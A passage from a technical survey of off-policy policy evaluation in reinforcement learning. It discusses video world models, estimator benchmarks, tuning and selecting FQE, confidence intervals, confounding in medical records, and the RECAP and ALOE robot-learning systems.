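Chung and colleagues train a model that takes a state, an action and a number $n$, and directly predicts the state the policy will reach after $n$ steps. This provides multi-step targets for the policy being evaluated without feeding one predicted state into the next. However, the model learns its long-range predictions from its own shorter ones, so it bootstraps states instead of values. When they used it to train policies on 100 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 14% higher than that of the strongest alternative.

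### Checking video world models against real robots

For robots that act from camera images, the learned simulator is often a video model that generates the next frames from the robot's actions. A person or another model then judges whether the attempt succeeded. Researchers check these simulators by comparing simulated and real success rates across several policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between these rates as its main measure of quality. Another common measure, mean maximum rank violation, penalises wrongly ordered pairs of policies by the difference in their real success rates.

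*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluates six robot policies, each on the same 90 sessions, and reports a correlation of 0.983 between its estimates and real success rates. But the video model received each policy's action sequence in advance, so the policies didn't react to the generated video. The actions can also indicate whether an attempt failed, since a robot that misses an object may reach for it again.

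*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which the policy chooses each action based on the generated frames. An error in the video can then lead the policy to take an action it would not have taken in reality.

The real success rates are also noisy. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, using 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones per policy. If the policies' true success rates had an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 points, that many attempts would give even a perfect simulator a correlation of only about 0.91. A very good simulator would therefore be hard to distinguish from a perfect one.

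Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and the simulator gives 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that simulated success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies.

The errors often make policies look too good. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier than in reality, although the comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause is that a video model may show a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to the results of that paper's baseline model implies that the model overestimates weak policies most. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of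 the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time.

Further training reduced DreamTrue's average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator instead of real robots. *Physical Canvas* (2026) tested three policies on four tasks with real robots. Training its video model to track the physical state as well as the images raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89, though one task barely improved because its results were already close to the maximum.

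These checks also apply only to the policies the researchers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), which surveys earlier systems such as WorldGym and WorldEval, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. For example, if the video model often shows a loose grip as a successful grasp, it may rank a policy that grips loosely above one that grips firmly.

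## Benchmark comparisons and the problem of tuning an estimator

A benchmark tests estimators on problems where the right answer is available. Researchers give each estimator a log, collect its estimates for several policies, then run those policies and compare the results with the estimates. In these studies, bootstrapping and fitted models usually do better than reweighted returns, but the best estimator depends on the task and the log. The studies also leave open how to choose a learned estimator's settings in practice. An evaluator can't pick the settings whose estimates come closest to the true value, because that value is unknown.

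### Duck hunting with tables

Păduraru and colleagues compared five estimators on their simulated duck population. Each year, a policy either bans hunting or allows hunters to take 30% of the birds. The logged data came from a policy that banned hunting 80% of the time. One target policy usually allowed hunting only when birds and ponds were plentiful, and the other allowed it 80% of the time regardless.

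Two estimators reweighted whole trajectories, one dividing by the number of trajectories and the other by the sum of the weights. Two others bootstrapped, averaging each reward plus the estimated value of the next state, weighted by only a single step's probability ratio. The last estimator counted transitions to build a model of the population and computed the policy's value in it. FQE wasn't in the study, but when it stores values in a table, it gives the same answer as a model built from counts, apart from the values it assigns to actions missing from the data.

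Reweighting whole trajectories did worst in every setting, even with normalised weights. The gap was widest for the policy that nearly always allows hunting, which reduces the population to states that rarely appear in the log. The normalised one-step estimator did well in every setting.

The counted model beat it only once, by luck. The model needs a default reward for any action missing from the log, and the researchers had set this default to 0. That happened to be nearly right because heavy hunting soon leaves hardly any ducks to shoot. With a default of 10, the model's error rose sharply. The results were similar on ten randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions.

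These problems were small enough for tables, so they couldn't show what happens when a function class fails to represent the values.

### Thirty-three estimators

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran thousands of experiments with 33 estimators in eight environments, from small graphs to an Atari driving game with pixel input. They varied episode length, log size, the randomness of the environment and the distance between the logging and evaluated policies. They measured the true values with 10,000 rollouts and counted how often each estimator's error came within 10% of the lowest.

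| Estimator | Near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% |
| FQE | 23.7% |
| State-frequency weights | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q(λ), a multi-step version of FQE | 15.0% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |

Even the most successful estimator was near the top less than a third of the time. These percentages also depend on the mix of experiments, so importance sampling would have done better on a benchmark with more short episodes.

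The conditions under which each method did well are more useful than the ranking:

- **FQE** did best with little data, random environments and a large difference between the policies.
- **Frequency weights** were very competitive over long horizons when a table could store the states. With pixels they often did worse than other learned methods, because they require a measure of similarity between states and a good one is hard to choose for images.
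- **Importance sampling** was worth considering only for short episodes and similar policies. The weighted per-decision form tended to be the best of the four versions, which supports the later judgement in Wang's slides over the early results of Precup and colleagues.
- **Combined estimators** such as MAGIC were much better than purely learned ones when the state description left out important information. They lost their advantage when the evaluator had to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities and did it badly.

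Voloshin and colleagues took each estimator's settings from publications, released code or its inventors' advice, and kept them fixed within each environment. This makes the comparison fair, but someone evaluating a policy on a new problem has no such settings to copy.

### The same estimators on easy and hard logs

DOPE, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, has two halves. In the easier half, the logs come from agents that were still learning, so they contain good and bad behaviour. The target policies were trained on those same logs, so they tend to visit states that the logs cover. The table gives the median over nine simulated control tasks. No policy's value can exceed 200, and regret is expressed as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

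| Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| FQE, distributional loss | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| FQE, squared loss | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Standard model | 30.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Frequency weights (DICE) | 31.4 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Frequency weights (VPM) | 46.2 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

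On some tasks, methods with higher medians did much worse than methods with lower ones. On the task of making a simulated humanoid run, importance sampling had a rank correlation of 0.91, while FQE with a squared loss had −0.02. On a task that involved inserting a ball, the autoregressive model had a rank correlation of −0.33, compared with 0.63 for the distributional version of FQE. The autoregressive model gave all the policies similar values when it did worse, whereas FQE greatly overestimated poor policies. FQE's mistake is more dangerous for anyone about to deploy the top-rated policy, because that policy may be a poor one.

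Importance sampling was at a disadvantage here. DOPE doesn't supply the behaviour policy's probabilities, so Fu and colleagues estimated them from the log. Some target policies were also deterministic, so the researchers had to add a little random noise to those policies' actions to compute any weights. With continuous actions and so little noise, a logged action gets almost no weight unless it nearly matches the policy's choice.

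The harder half uses logs from human operators, random actions and finished policies, and its target policies were trained separately. FQE had the lowest median error, 398 against 604 for importance sampling, but did not rank policies any better. The median rank correlations were 0.21 for FQE, 0.23 for importance sampling and 0.26 for the doubly robust estimator. Most of these tasks have only 11 policies, and ranking them at random would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so differences of a few hundredths over 25 tasks mean very little. The results for this half don't include fitted models.

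The choice of logged data mattered as much as the choice of estimator. On the HalfCheetah robot, with the same policies and algorithm each time, FQE's rank correlation was 0.78 when it used an expert's data, 0.62 with a mixture of expert and moderately good data, and −0.11 with data from random actions. These figures are uncertain, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.41, but a drop that large is unlikely to be noise.

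### Random discounts that miss the best policy

A 2026 experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows why making a log as random as possible isn't enough.

A simulated firm serves 40 customers per episode and offers each one a discount from six levels between 0 and 25%. Customers compare the offer with a reference discount, the average of the discounts offered so far. Large early discounts therefore make later customers harder to please. The best of six candidate policies charges full price 75% of the time and offers a random discount otherwise. Its value is 3.95, compared with 3.61 for the worst policy.

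The survey evaluated all six from three kinds of log, each with 500 episodes. In the first, every discount was chosen at random. The second came from the firm's existing policy, which maximises immediate profit, with some random exploration added. The third came from seven past policies, with one used per episode. The table gives rank correlation, then regret, averaged over ten seeds.

| Estimator | Random log | Existing policy's log | Mixed log |
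|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | −0.04, 0.21 | −0.33, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | 0.05, 0.18 | −0.17, 0.18 | 0.42, 0.07 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | −0.30, 0.27 | −0.65, 0.33 | 0.03, 0.27 |

The random log contains every discount many times, but it has few examples of the states the best policy usually visits. Random discounts average about 12.5%, and the reference discount settles near that average. Under the best policy, the average discount is below 4%, so the reference drifts down towards that level. Random choices almost never produce the long run of mostly full-price offers needed to bring it that low. As a result, 75% of the best policy's visits were to reference discounts below the first percentile of the random log. FQE had to extrapolate how customers would respond there, and it undervalued the best policy by 0.23, a large error compared with the 0.34 difference between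 the best and worst policies.

Importance sampling failed on the same log because there were too many steps. Compared with a random choice among six discounts, a candidate policy that picks its preferred discount 75% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time has importance ratios of 4.5 and 0.3. The mean squared ratio is 3.45 per step, which compounds to about 3 × 10²¹ over 40 steps. For the best policy, the effective sample size was about 1.5 out of 500 episodes.

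Both methods did better with the mixed log. Its seven policies settled at different reference discounts, so together they visited the states required for FQE, and none of the best policy's visits fell below the mixed log's first percentile. FQE's error for that policy shrank to −0.03.

Importance sampling benefited from episodes that closely resembled a candidate's own behaviour. The 500 episodes were split among seven policies, or about 71 each, and the effective sample sizes for the three fixed-discount candidates were 69, 72 and 69. The reweighting in effect selected the episodes that a candidate's own policy had produced. Candidates without a counterpart among the seven gained little. The policy trained by conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, still had an effective sample size of 1.5.

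But importance sampling chose no better policies than before, with regret of 0.27 on both the random and mixed logs. One likely reason is that the per-decision form divides by all 500 episodes. If a candidate's own 71 episodes have weights of about 1 and most of the others have weights near 0, the estimate of later rewards is usually far too low, and the missing weight belongs to rare episodes that the log may not contain. Effective sample size doesn't reveal this, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would probably have helped.

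### Who tunes the estimator?

To run FQE, an evaluator has to choose a network size, a learning rate, a loss function and a number of training steps. In ordinary supervised learning, one would try several settings and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The equivalent for FQE would be to check its estimates against held-out returns from the target policy, but an evaluator who had those returns could average them to estimate the policy's value without FQE.

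An estimator's settings can noticeably affect its accuracy. The two versions of FQE in DOPE run the same algorithm with different networks and losses, yet their median errors were 12.7 and 27.9. On the humanoid task, one had a rank correlation of 0.74 and the other −0.02. An evaluator with only the log would have had no obvious reason to choose the better version.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They tested whether FQE could be used to choose the settings of policy-learning algorithms. For each of ten simulated tasks, some with camera images as input, they trained 256 policies using three algorithms with different settings. Behavioural cloning copies logged actions, CRR copies them but favours those with high estimated values, and D4PG looks for the actions its critic rates highest, however rare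 they are in the log.

Each policy came with a critic from its own training, and nearly all of these critics overestimated their policies. D4PG's critics were the worst, and on the humanoid tasks they made it look like the best algorithm when it was the worst. Fitting a new Q-function to each finished policy with FQE greatly reduced the overestimation, even though FQE used the same data and the same kind of update. The important difference is that the policy stays fixed during FQE, so it can't adapt to the critic's mistakes.

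FQE's rank correlation with the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks for behavioural cloning and CRR, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. This fits DOPE, where estimators also did better on policies that stayed close to the logged data. A cautious policy therefore has the advantage that its value can be estimated more reliably, even if a bolder one might perform slightly better.

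Paine and colleagues used one default configuration of FQE throughout, so they did not solve the problem of tuning it. They varied only the number of training steps, and only on the simplest group of tasks. More steps generally did no harm, although on one task the estimates for D4PG policies eventually diverged. They call the choice of FQE's other settings an open problem. They also tried ranking policies by their critics' average TD error, which worked poorly, as expected given the weak link between Bellman error and value error.

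### Choosing among finished value functions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and try to solve a narrower version of it. They ask whether an evaluator who has run FQE on one target policy with several settings can use the log to decide which of the resulting Q-functions to trust.

Noise in the transitions makes the natural test, average squared TD error, misleading. Suppose a robot reaching for an object gets a firm grip half the time, and then succeeds and earns 1, and otherwise gets a loose grip, fails and earns 0. The true values are 0.5 at the start, 1 with a firm grip and 0 with a loose one. An estimate of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 for the same states is wrong, but its average squared TD error is lower than that of the true values.

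| Candidate | Average squared TD error | Tournament loss |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.125 | 0 |
| Wrong values | 0.065 | 0.0375 |

The wrong candidate has about half the squared error, even though its start value is too high by 0.1. Its error is lower because its values for the two grips are closer together, so the value changes less between the start and either grip.

The last column shows the alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, called LSTD-Tournament. Instead of squaring the TD error, it multiplies the error by the value that some candidate gives to the same state and action, and then averages over the log:

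$$\mathcal{L}(Q_i) = \max_k \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} Q_k(s,a)\Big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_i(s',a')\Big)\right|.$$

For the true Q-function, the TD errors after any state and action average zero, so their product with any function of the state and action also averages zero. Random transitions therefore add no bias. A wrong candidate's positive and negative errors can still cancel, so the loss multiplies the errors by each candidate $Q_k$ in turn and keeps the worst result. The evaluator picks the candidate with the smallest loss.

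Liu and colleagues prove that the error of the chosen estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. BVFT, an earlier method with a comparable guarantee, needs 16 times as much data to halve its error. The new guarantee requires the true Q-function to be among the candidates and the log to have enough coverage to distinguish it from the others.

Coverage remains the harder condition to meet. In the corridor log that lacked the step down from S3, guessing 0, 5 or the correct value of 1 for that step gives a Q-function with zero TD error on every logged step. LSTD-Tournament gives all three Q-functions a loss of zero, and no rule that uses only the log could do better.

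To test their method, Liu and colleagues needed candidates whose quality they could control. Earlier researchers had produced candidates with FQE, but its training was unstable and often diverged on policies trained by conservative Q-learning. Liu and colleagues used Monte Carlo rollouts instead. They created 15 versions of a hopping-robot simulation with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of noise, and treated each version as a candidate model of reality. They calculated each candidate's Q-values by averaging the returns from rollouts in that version.

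The rules they compared need Q-values only at the states and actions in the log, so a log of 3,200 transitions requires 6,400 values for each policy and candidate. At 128 rollouts per value, that is about 820,000 rollouts. This takes a lot of computation, but it avoids fitting a network, so there is no learning rate to choose, and the precision depends on the number of rollouts.

LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable of the selection rules. Some other rules beat it in particular cases but failed badly when the researchers changed which version of the environment they treated as the true one. Choosing the model whose predicted next states were closest to the logged ones worked poorly when the true environment was noisy. The researchers were surprised that LSTD-Tournament also generally beat more elaborate rules that could use the candidate models.

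Selection was hardest when the candidates were moderately different. Nearly identical candidates give nearly identical estimates, so a wrong choice makes little difference, and very different ones are easy to tell apart. Errors rose for all methods when none of the candidates was correct, as is usual in practice. The tests used a single robot, so it is too early to say that the method solves FQE's tuning problem.

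### Checks that the log allows

Monte Carlo methods have less to tune than learned value functions and are easier to check. A plain average has no settings, and an evaluator can tune Monte Carlo regression on held-out returns if the log comes from the target policy. Importance sampling requires some choices, such as where to cap the weights, but a low effective sample size at least shows when a few episodes dominate the estimate.

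FQE allows one check against real returns. The evaluator can use FQE to estimate the behaviour policy's value, then compare the estimate with the average logged return. The economics survey required this check before accepting its FQE settings. For the policy that generated each log, the error had to average less than 0.05 over the seeds and stay below 0.20 in every seed. The estimates also had to stay about the same when the number of training steps doubled.

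FQE passed both tests but still ranked the candidates badly. With the existing policy's log, FQE's error was 0.03 for that policy and −0.53 for the best policy. With the random log, the errors were 0.01 and −0.23. The check is still worth doing because it catches broken code, diverging networks and poor learning rates. But it tests the network only on states in the log, and most of the error came from states outside it.

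The two methods therefore failed differently on the same log. The reweighted estimate had an effective sample size of 1.5 out of 500, a clear sign that the evaluator should ignore it. FQE's estimate was just as useless for ranking but looked reasonable. To find the problem, the evaluator would have needed to check whether the log covers the situations the target policy leads to, such as a long run of mostly full-price offers.

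### What the error bars leave out

The central limit theorem gives a confidence interval for an average of independent on-policy returns directly from the standard error. The same formula applies to reweighted returns if their variance is finite, but it can require a very large log to be accurate.

In the earlier 20-step example, the target policy takes the first of two actions 90% of the time and the logging policy takes it half the time. Suppose the log has 10,000 episodes, each with a return of 1. The true standard error of the ordinary importance sampling estimate is about 1.4, and nearly all of it comes from episodes in which the logging policy takes the first action 19 or 20 times. About 82% of such logs contain no such episode. In those logs, the estimate averages 0.61 when the true value is 1, and the calculated standard error is typically about 0.2, so the evaluator would report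 an interval several times too narrow.

FQE has no simple formula of this kind, so evaluators can use Kostrikov and Nachum's resampling method, which refits FQE on many resampled copies of the log. With 100 copies and the 50,000 training steps per fit used in the economics survey, this takes 5 million steps per policy. If each fit also starts from a new random seed, the spread of the results includes the effect of the seed.

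The interval doesn't account for errors that every resampled copy shares. The corridor log lacks the step down from S3, so every copy lacks it too. If FQE uses a table whose entry for that step starts at 5, every sufficiently large copy gives an estimate of 4.71. The interval then has zero width, at a value more than four times the largest possible return. With a network, different seeds might produce different guesses and so reveal some of the uncertainty, but they might also all generalise in the same wrong way.

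The pricing experiment has the same difficulty. FQE's error of −0.53 for the best policy is an average over ten seeds, so it is mostly bias. Resampling measures variation around the average estimate, so it would show little of an error that shifts every estimate in the same direction.

An interval calculated only from a fitted model's simulated rollouts does not account for errors in the model. Refitting the model to resampled logs adds the uncertainty due to limited data.

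| Interval | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average of on-policy returns | Luck in the sampled episodes | Time limits, dependence between episodes, rare outcomes not yet seen |
| Average of reweighted returns | The same, plus variation in the observed weights | Large weights missing from the log, wrong action probabilities |
| FQE refitted to resampled logs | Limited data, and the seed if it changes | Gaps in coverage, values the network can't represent, the choice of settings |
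| Many rollouts in one fitted model | Luck in the simulated episodes | Every error in the model |
| Rollouts in models refitted to resampled logs | Limited data and luck in the simulated episodes | Gaps in coverage, the wrong kind of model |

Evaluators can also repeat FQE with several plausible settings and report the range. A wide range is evidence that the estimate depends on choices the data didn't determine. The range isn't a confidence interval, though, because there is no guarantee that any of the settings is good.

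### Patient records

In medicine, there is often no way to find out which estimator was right, because real patient records don't include the policies' true values. The 2021 study *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* used simulated sepsis patients, so the true values were known. It found that FQE ranked treatment policies best but took a lot of computation.

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, 80% of whom survived, with ten treatment decisions for each patient. An evaluator wants to know what percentage would survive under a new treatment policy. Weighted importance sampling gives 92%, FQE gives 84% and a fitted model gives 79%. The new policy would save lives according to the first two estimates but lead to more deaths according to the third.

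If the effective sample size is 15, the reweighted estimate has an interval of roughly 78% to 100%. Both of the other estimates fall within it, so it can't show which is right. Resampling might give FQE an interval of 82% to 86% and the model an interval of 77% to 81%. These don't overlap, which suggests that at least one method has an error its interval leaves out, but doesn't show which method. The evaluator can look for treatments or patient conditions that the new policy would produce but the records lack. If there are many, the records can't show whether the policy is an improvement.

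Importance sampling is easier in short clinical trials, and bootstrapping may also help less there. Păduraru and colleagues point out that epidemiologists often include a patient's earlier treatments in the state. Patients with different histories then never share a state, which removes most of bootstrapping's advantage in variance.

Estimators can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which ones. Doctors can tell at the bedside, and they give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises survival from 50% to 70% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones.

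| Policy | True survival | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 82.5% | 75% |
| Treat no one | 70% | 82% |

The drug helps both groups, but it looks harmful in the records because most patients who received it were severely ill. Importance sampling, FQE and a fitted model all give the figures in the last column. With thousands of patients, the intervals would be narrow, the effective sample size would be half the size of the log, and FQE would reproduce the doctors' survival rate of 78.5% exactly.

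The economics survey lists sequential exchangeability, the condition that fails here, among the requirements for a causal interpretation. The condition holds if, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. An evaluator can't check this from the log, and has to ask the doctors what they look at when they decide or use data from a trial that assigned the drug at random.

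## Robot learning with values from logged returns and values for the current policy

A robot that folds laundry or makes espresso can take minutes per attempt, and someone then has to unfold the shirt or clean the machine, so running thousands of rollouts for every new version of a policy is impractical. The reward is usually a single success or failure at the end of the attempt. The logged data contains human demonstrations, attempts by several older policies, and attempts in which a person took over partway through.

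An engineer can fit a value function to the returns in such a log. This is simple, but it estimates the value of the policy that collected the data. The alternative is to bootstrap with the current policy's actions, which targets the current policy's value but brings back the problems of coverage and divergence. Two recent robot systems, RECAP and ALOE, take opposite approaches. Both use the values to improve the policy rather than to evaluate it, so most of the evidence is indirect, consisting of the success rates of the final robots.

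### RECAP and its 201 bins

RECAP is the training method behind $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, start from a human judgement of whether each attempt succeeded. Every step costs 1, success costs nothing more, and failure brings a large penalty. The return from any moment of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left. They rescale the returns for each task to lie between −1 and 0, sort them into 201 bins, and train a network to predict the right bin from the images $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$:

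$$\min_\phi\; -\sum_{\text{episodes}}\sum_t \log p_\phi\big(\mathrm{bin}(G_t)\mid o_t,\ell\big), \qquad V(o_t,\ell)=\sum_{b} p_\phi(b\mid o_t,\ell)\,v(b).$$

Here $v(b)$ is the value that bin $b$ represents, and the loss is cross-entropy. The targets contain no predictions, so this is Monte Carlo regression done as classification over bins.

The bins keep information that a single number would lose. Suppose a task lasts at most 1,000 steps, and from one position half the attempts succeed in 400 more steps, for a value of −0.4, while the other half fail, for a value of −1. The network should put half its probability near each value. The average is −0.7, the same as for a position where success is certain but takes 700 more steps. RECAP then uses only the average, so it treats the two positions as equally good.

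RECAP computes an action's advantage by taking an n-step return and subtracting the predicted value of the state where it starts. If the robot is predicted to be 500 steps from success, and 50 steps later is predicted to be 400 steps away, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.40 + 0.50 = +0.05. The n-step return includes a predicted value, but that prediction is never used to train the value function. During policy training, actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", as do all human corrections. During deployment, the robot always receives the positive label.

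Amin and colleagues concede that this estimator is less optimal than an off-policy Q-function, but they found it "simple and highly reliable". Compared with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, the final model more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, where a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up, two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%.

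These results don't isolate the effect of the estimator. The researchers compared RECAP with two other ways of training the policy on the same robot data, and RECAP performed far better, but that comparison tests how the policy uses the values. They would need to train a second robot in the same way, but with a bootstrapped critic, to find out whether the Monte Carlo estimator helped or merely did no harm.

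The theory behind RECAP also guarantees an improvement over the average behaviour in the log, which mixes people and old policies, but not necessarily over the latest policy. If half the log comes from a policy that succeeds 50% of the time and half from the latest one, which succeeds 80% of the time, the average success rate is roughly 65%. A new policy with a 70% success rate would satisfy the guarantee but be worse than the latest one. Box assembly got slower after the first round of RECAP, then doubled its throughput after the second. The difference between the logged behaviour and the latest policy is only one possible reason for the initial slowdown.

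### ALOE and the current policy

A mismatch between the data and the current policy can make value estimates too low or too high. Suppose the log contains 100 occasions when a robot dropped a phone case. Older policies dropped it 90 times and recovered nine times, while the latest policy dropped it ten times and recovered eight times. Monte Carlo regression on the whole log estimates a 17% chance of recovery, but the latest policy's chance is about 80%. When an operator steps in and finishes the job, the estimate is too high because the return reflects the operator's skill as well as the robot's.

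The mix of data in the log also keeps changing. In one task in *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people controlled the robot in 81% of the frames at first and in 6% by the last round of training.

ALOE learns a Q-function for the current policy. The Q-function scores sequences of 50 actions, which take under two seconds at the robot's control rate. Training is close to FQE with chunked targets, and the current policy supplies the next sequence. ALOE trains two Q-estimates and uses the lower one to compare actions, to guard against overestimates. The policy then imitates the logged sequences, giving more weight to those that score above its own average.

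Yang and colleagues compared ALOE with DAgger and AWR. DAgger copies successful data without using values, while AWR uses Monte Carlo state values and the same kind of weighted imitation as ALOE. They also built a version of RECAP for one task. The table shows success rates over 60 trials per task.

| Task | DAgger | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 43% | 65% | | 80% |
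| Laundry folding | 43% | 52% | | 59% |
| Product sorting | 82% | 80% | | 87% |
| Phone assembly | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

Averaged over the four tasks, ALOE beat AWR by about 11 points with a standard error of about 4, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The gap was wider when the robots had to sort objects they had never seen, where ALOE scored 69% and AWR scored 39%. DAgger scored 63% on those objects, so AWR's Monte Carlo values seem to have hurt performance there.

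The RECAP result is weak evidence about $\pi^*_{0.6}$, because this version of RECAP used an older robot model and gave the positive label only to human corrections and the top 10% of other samples. RECAP and AWR used the same Monte Carlo critic design here, but their results still differed by 10 points.

### How much of the gain comes from bootstrapping?

ALOE differs from AWR in several ways, and Yang and colleagues removed them in stages. On laundry folding, the full method succeeded 58.7% of the time. Hiding the actions from the critic, so that it scored only states, lowered this to 50.3%. Replacing the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns as well lowered it to 45.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 6.4 points. (Elsewhere *ALOE* gives an error of 0.8 points for the 58.7%, but that is far too small for 60 trials.)

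The last drop, which concerns bootstrapping, is 5.3 points with a standard error of about 9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −13 to +23. Detecting a true difference of 5.3 points with 80% power would take about 1,400 trials of each policy. With both features removed, ALOE is nominally much the same method as AWR, yet they scored 45.0% and 52.2% on laundry. This difference is larger than the one attributed to bootstrapping, which is another sign of how noisy the results are.

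Hiding the actions from the critic removed both action scoring and evaluation of the current policy, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A critic that doesn't take actions as input can't use the current policy's next action. Its target is the logged rewards plus the value of the next logged state, so it estimates the value of the mixture in the log. Yang and colleagues describe the last stage as removing bootstrapping and off-policy evaluation, meaning evaluation of the current policy, but the latter was already gone by then. The last stage is therefore a cleaner test of bootstrapping than their description suggests, although the Monte Carlo version may also have switched to bins and a different loss. It has too few trials to show what effect bootstrapping had.

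A more informative experiment would add a critic that scores actions but bootstraps from the next *logged* action. This critic evaluates the mixture, so comparing it with ALOE would measure the benefit of evaluating the current policy. Comparing it with Monte Carlo regression on states and actions would measure the benefit of bootstrapping.

Another of the ALOE experiments suggests that less bootstrapping is better. On phone packing, the success rate was 70% with one or five rewards before each prediction, 80% with 15 and 85% with 50. An attempt can last 2,000 steps, so, as with the combination lock, errors have fewer chances to build up with longer targets. The one-step version was only 5 points ahead of AWR's 65% on the same task. These figures are noisy too, since the 50-step version scored 85% here and 80% in the main comparison.

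The result that comes closest to testing evaluation itself compares the critics' predictions with actual returns on new rollouts of the current policy. The ordinary correlation was 0.96 for ALOE and 0.76 for the Monte Carlo critic, but the rank correlations were nearly equal, at 0.93 and 0.91. One would expect this if the Monte Carlo critic's predictions had the wrong scale but almost the right order. Both rank correlations probably overstate the critics' accuracy, though. Every step has a reward of -1, so the remaining return rises as a successful attempt goes on, and a critic that only counted steps would also do quite well.

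### An earlier surprise in grasping

If Monte Carlo values are often in the right order, the mismatch with the data may do less damage than the theory suggests. Quillen, Jang and colleagues (2018) came to this view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* after comparing several methods on a simulated arm. The arm had 15 steps to grasp an object from a bin, and the only reward was 1 for a successful grasp at the end. They trained each method on 10,000, 100,000 or a million grasp attempts by a random policy, in some cases adding a small amount of newer data. They then tested it on two tasks, grasping new objects and the harder task of picking a particular kind of object out of a cluttered bin.

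Monte Carlo regression on this data estimates how often an action leads to a successful grasp when the movements after it are random. Choosing actions by this estimate worked well, which is surprising because the resulting policy does not move randomly. Bootstrapped Q-learning did better with little data, which the researchers attribute partly to its lower variance. With the most data, Monte Carlo did slightly better on the harder task.

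They also tried removing the mismatch. Their corrected target subtracts the advantages of all the later logged actions from the return:

$$r_t + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\big(r_{t'} - A^*(s_{t'},a_{t'})\big),$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage under the best policy. Suppose a good approach puts the arm in a position worth 0.9, and a clumsy movement then cuts the chance of success to 0.1. The clumsy movement has an advantage of −0.8. The uncorrected returns average 0.1, which blames the approach for what came after it, while the corrected ones average 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. In practice the advantages have to come from the network, so the target is no longer purely Monte Carlo. The correction made the results a little less sensitive to settings, but plain Monte Carlo was not much worse in most cases. The exception was the smallest datasets with no newer data.

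One likely explanation is that, as in backgammon, only the ranking of the actions matters. If random movements lead to a grasp 10% of the time after the arm moves towards an object and 4% of the time after it moves away, both values are far too low for a competent policy, but the better action still has the higher value. The method fails when an action is better only if a competent policy follows it. Pushing an obstacle aside might lead to success 95% of the time under a competent policy and 2% under a random one, while snatching at the object immediately leads to success 60% and 5% of the time. Monte Carlo regression on the random policy's returns would choose to snatch because 5% is higher than 2%, even though a competent policy would do better by pushing the obstacle aside first.

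Quillen and colleagues also examined stability, meaning how much performance changes with the random seed and settings. Monte Carlo regression was fairly stable, as they expected, and so was bootstrapped Q-learning. DDPG was unstable. It also bootstraps, but it trains a second network to choose the actions, and the researchers attribute the instability to that network. Bootstrapping errors had little chance to build up, though, because the tasks had only 15 steps and the discount factor was at most 0.95, whereas the laundry task in *ALOE* allows up to 10,000 steps.

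### The same policy with different targets

When all the data come from one policy, both targets estimate the same values, so any difference between the critics comes from the targets. The best comparison of this kind is Wu and colleagues' study of success probabilities, which trained the same network with each target on 1,600 simulated attempts by a single policy. They preferred bootstrapping because its predictions were far more consistent over time, as described in the first section. Bootstrapping also separated successful attempts from failed ones slightly better, with an average rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.93. The difference was largest on the longest tasks, at 0.93 against 0.80.

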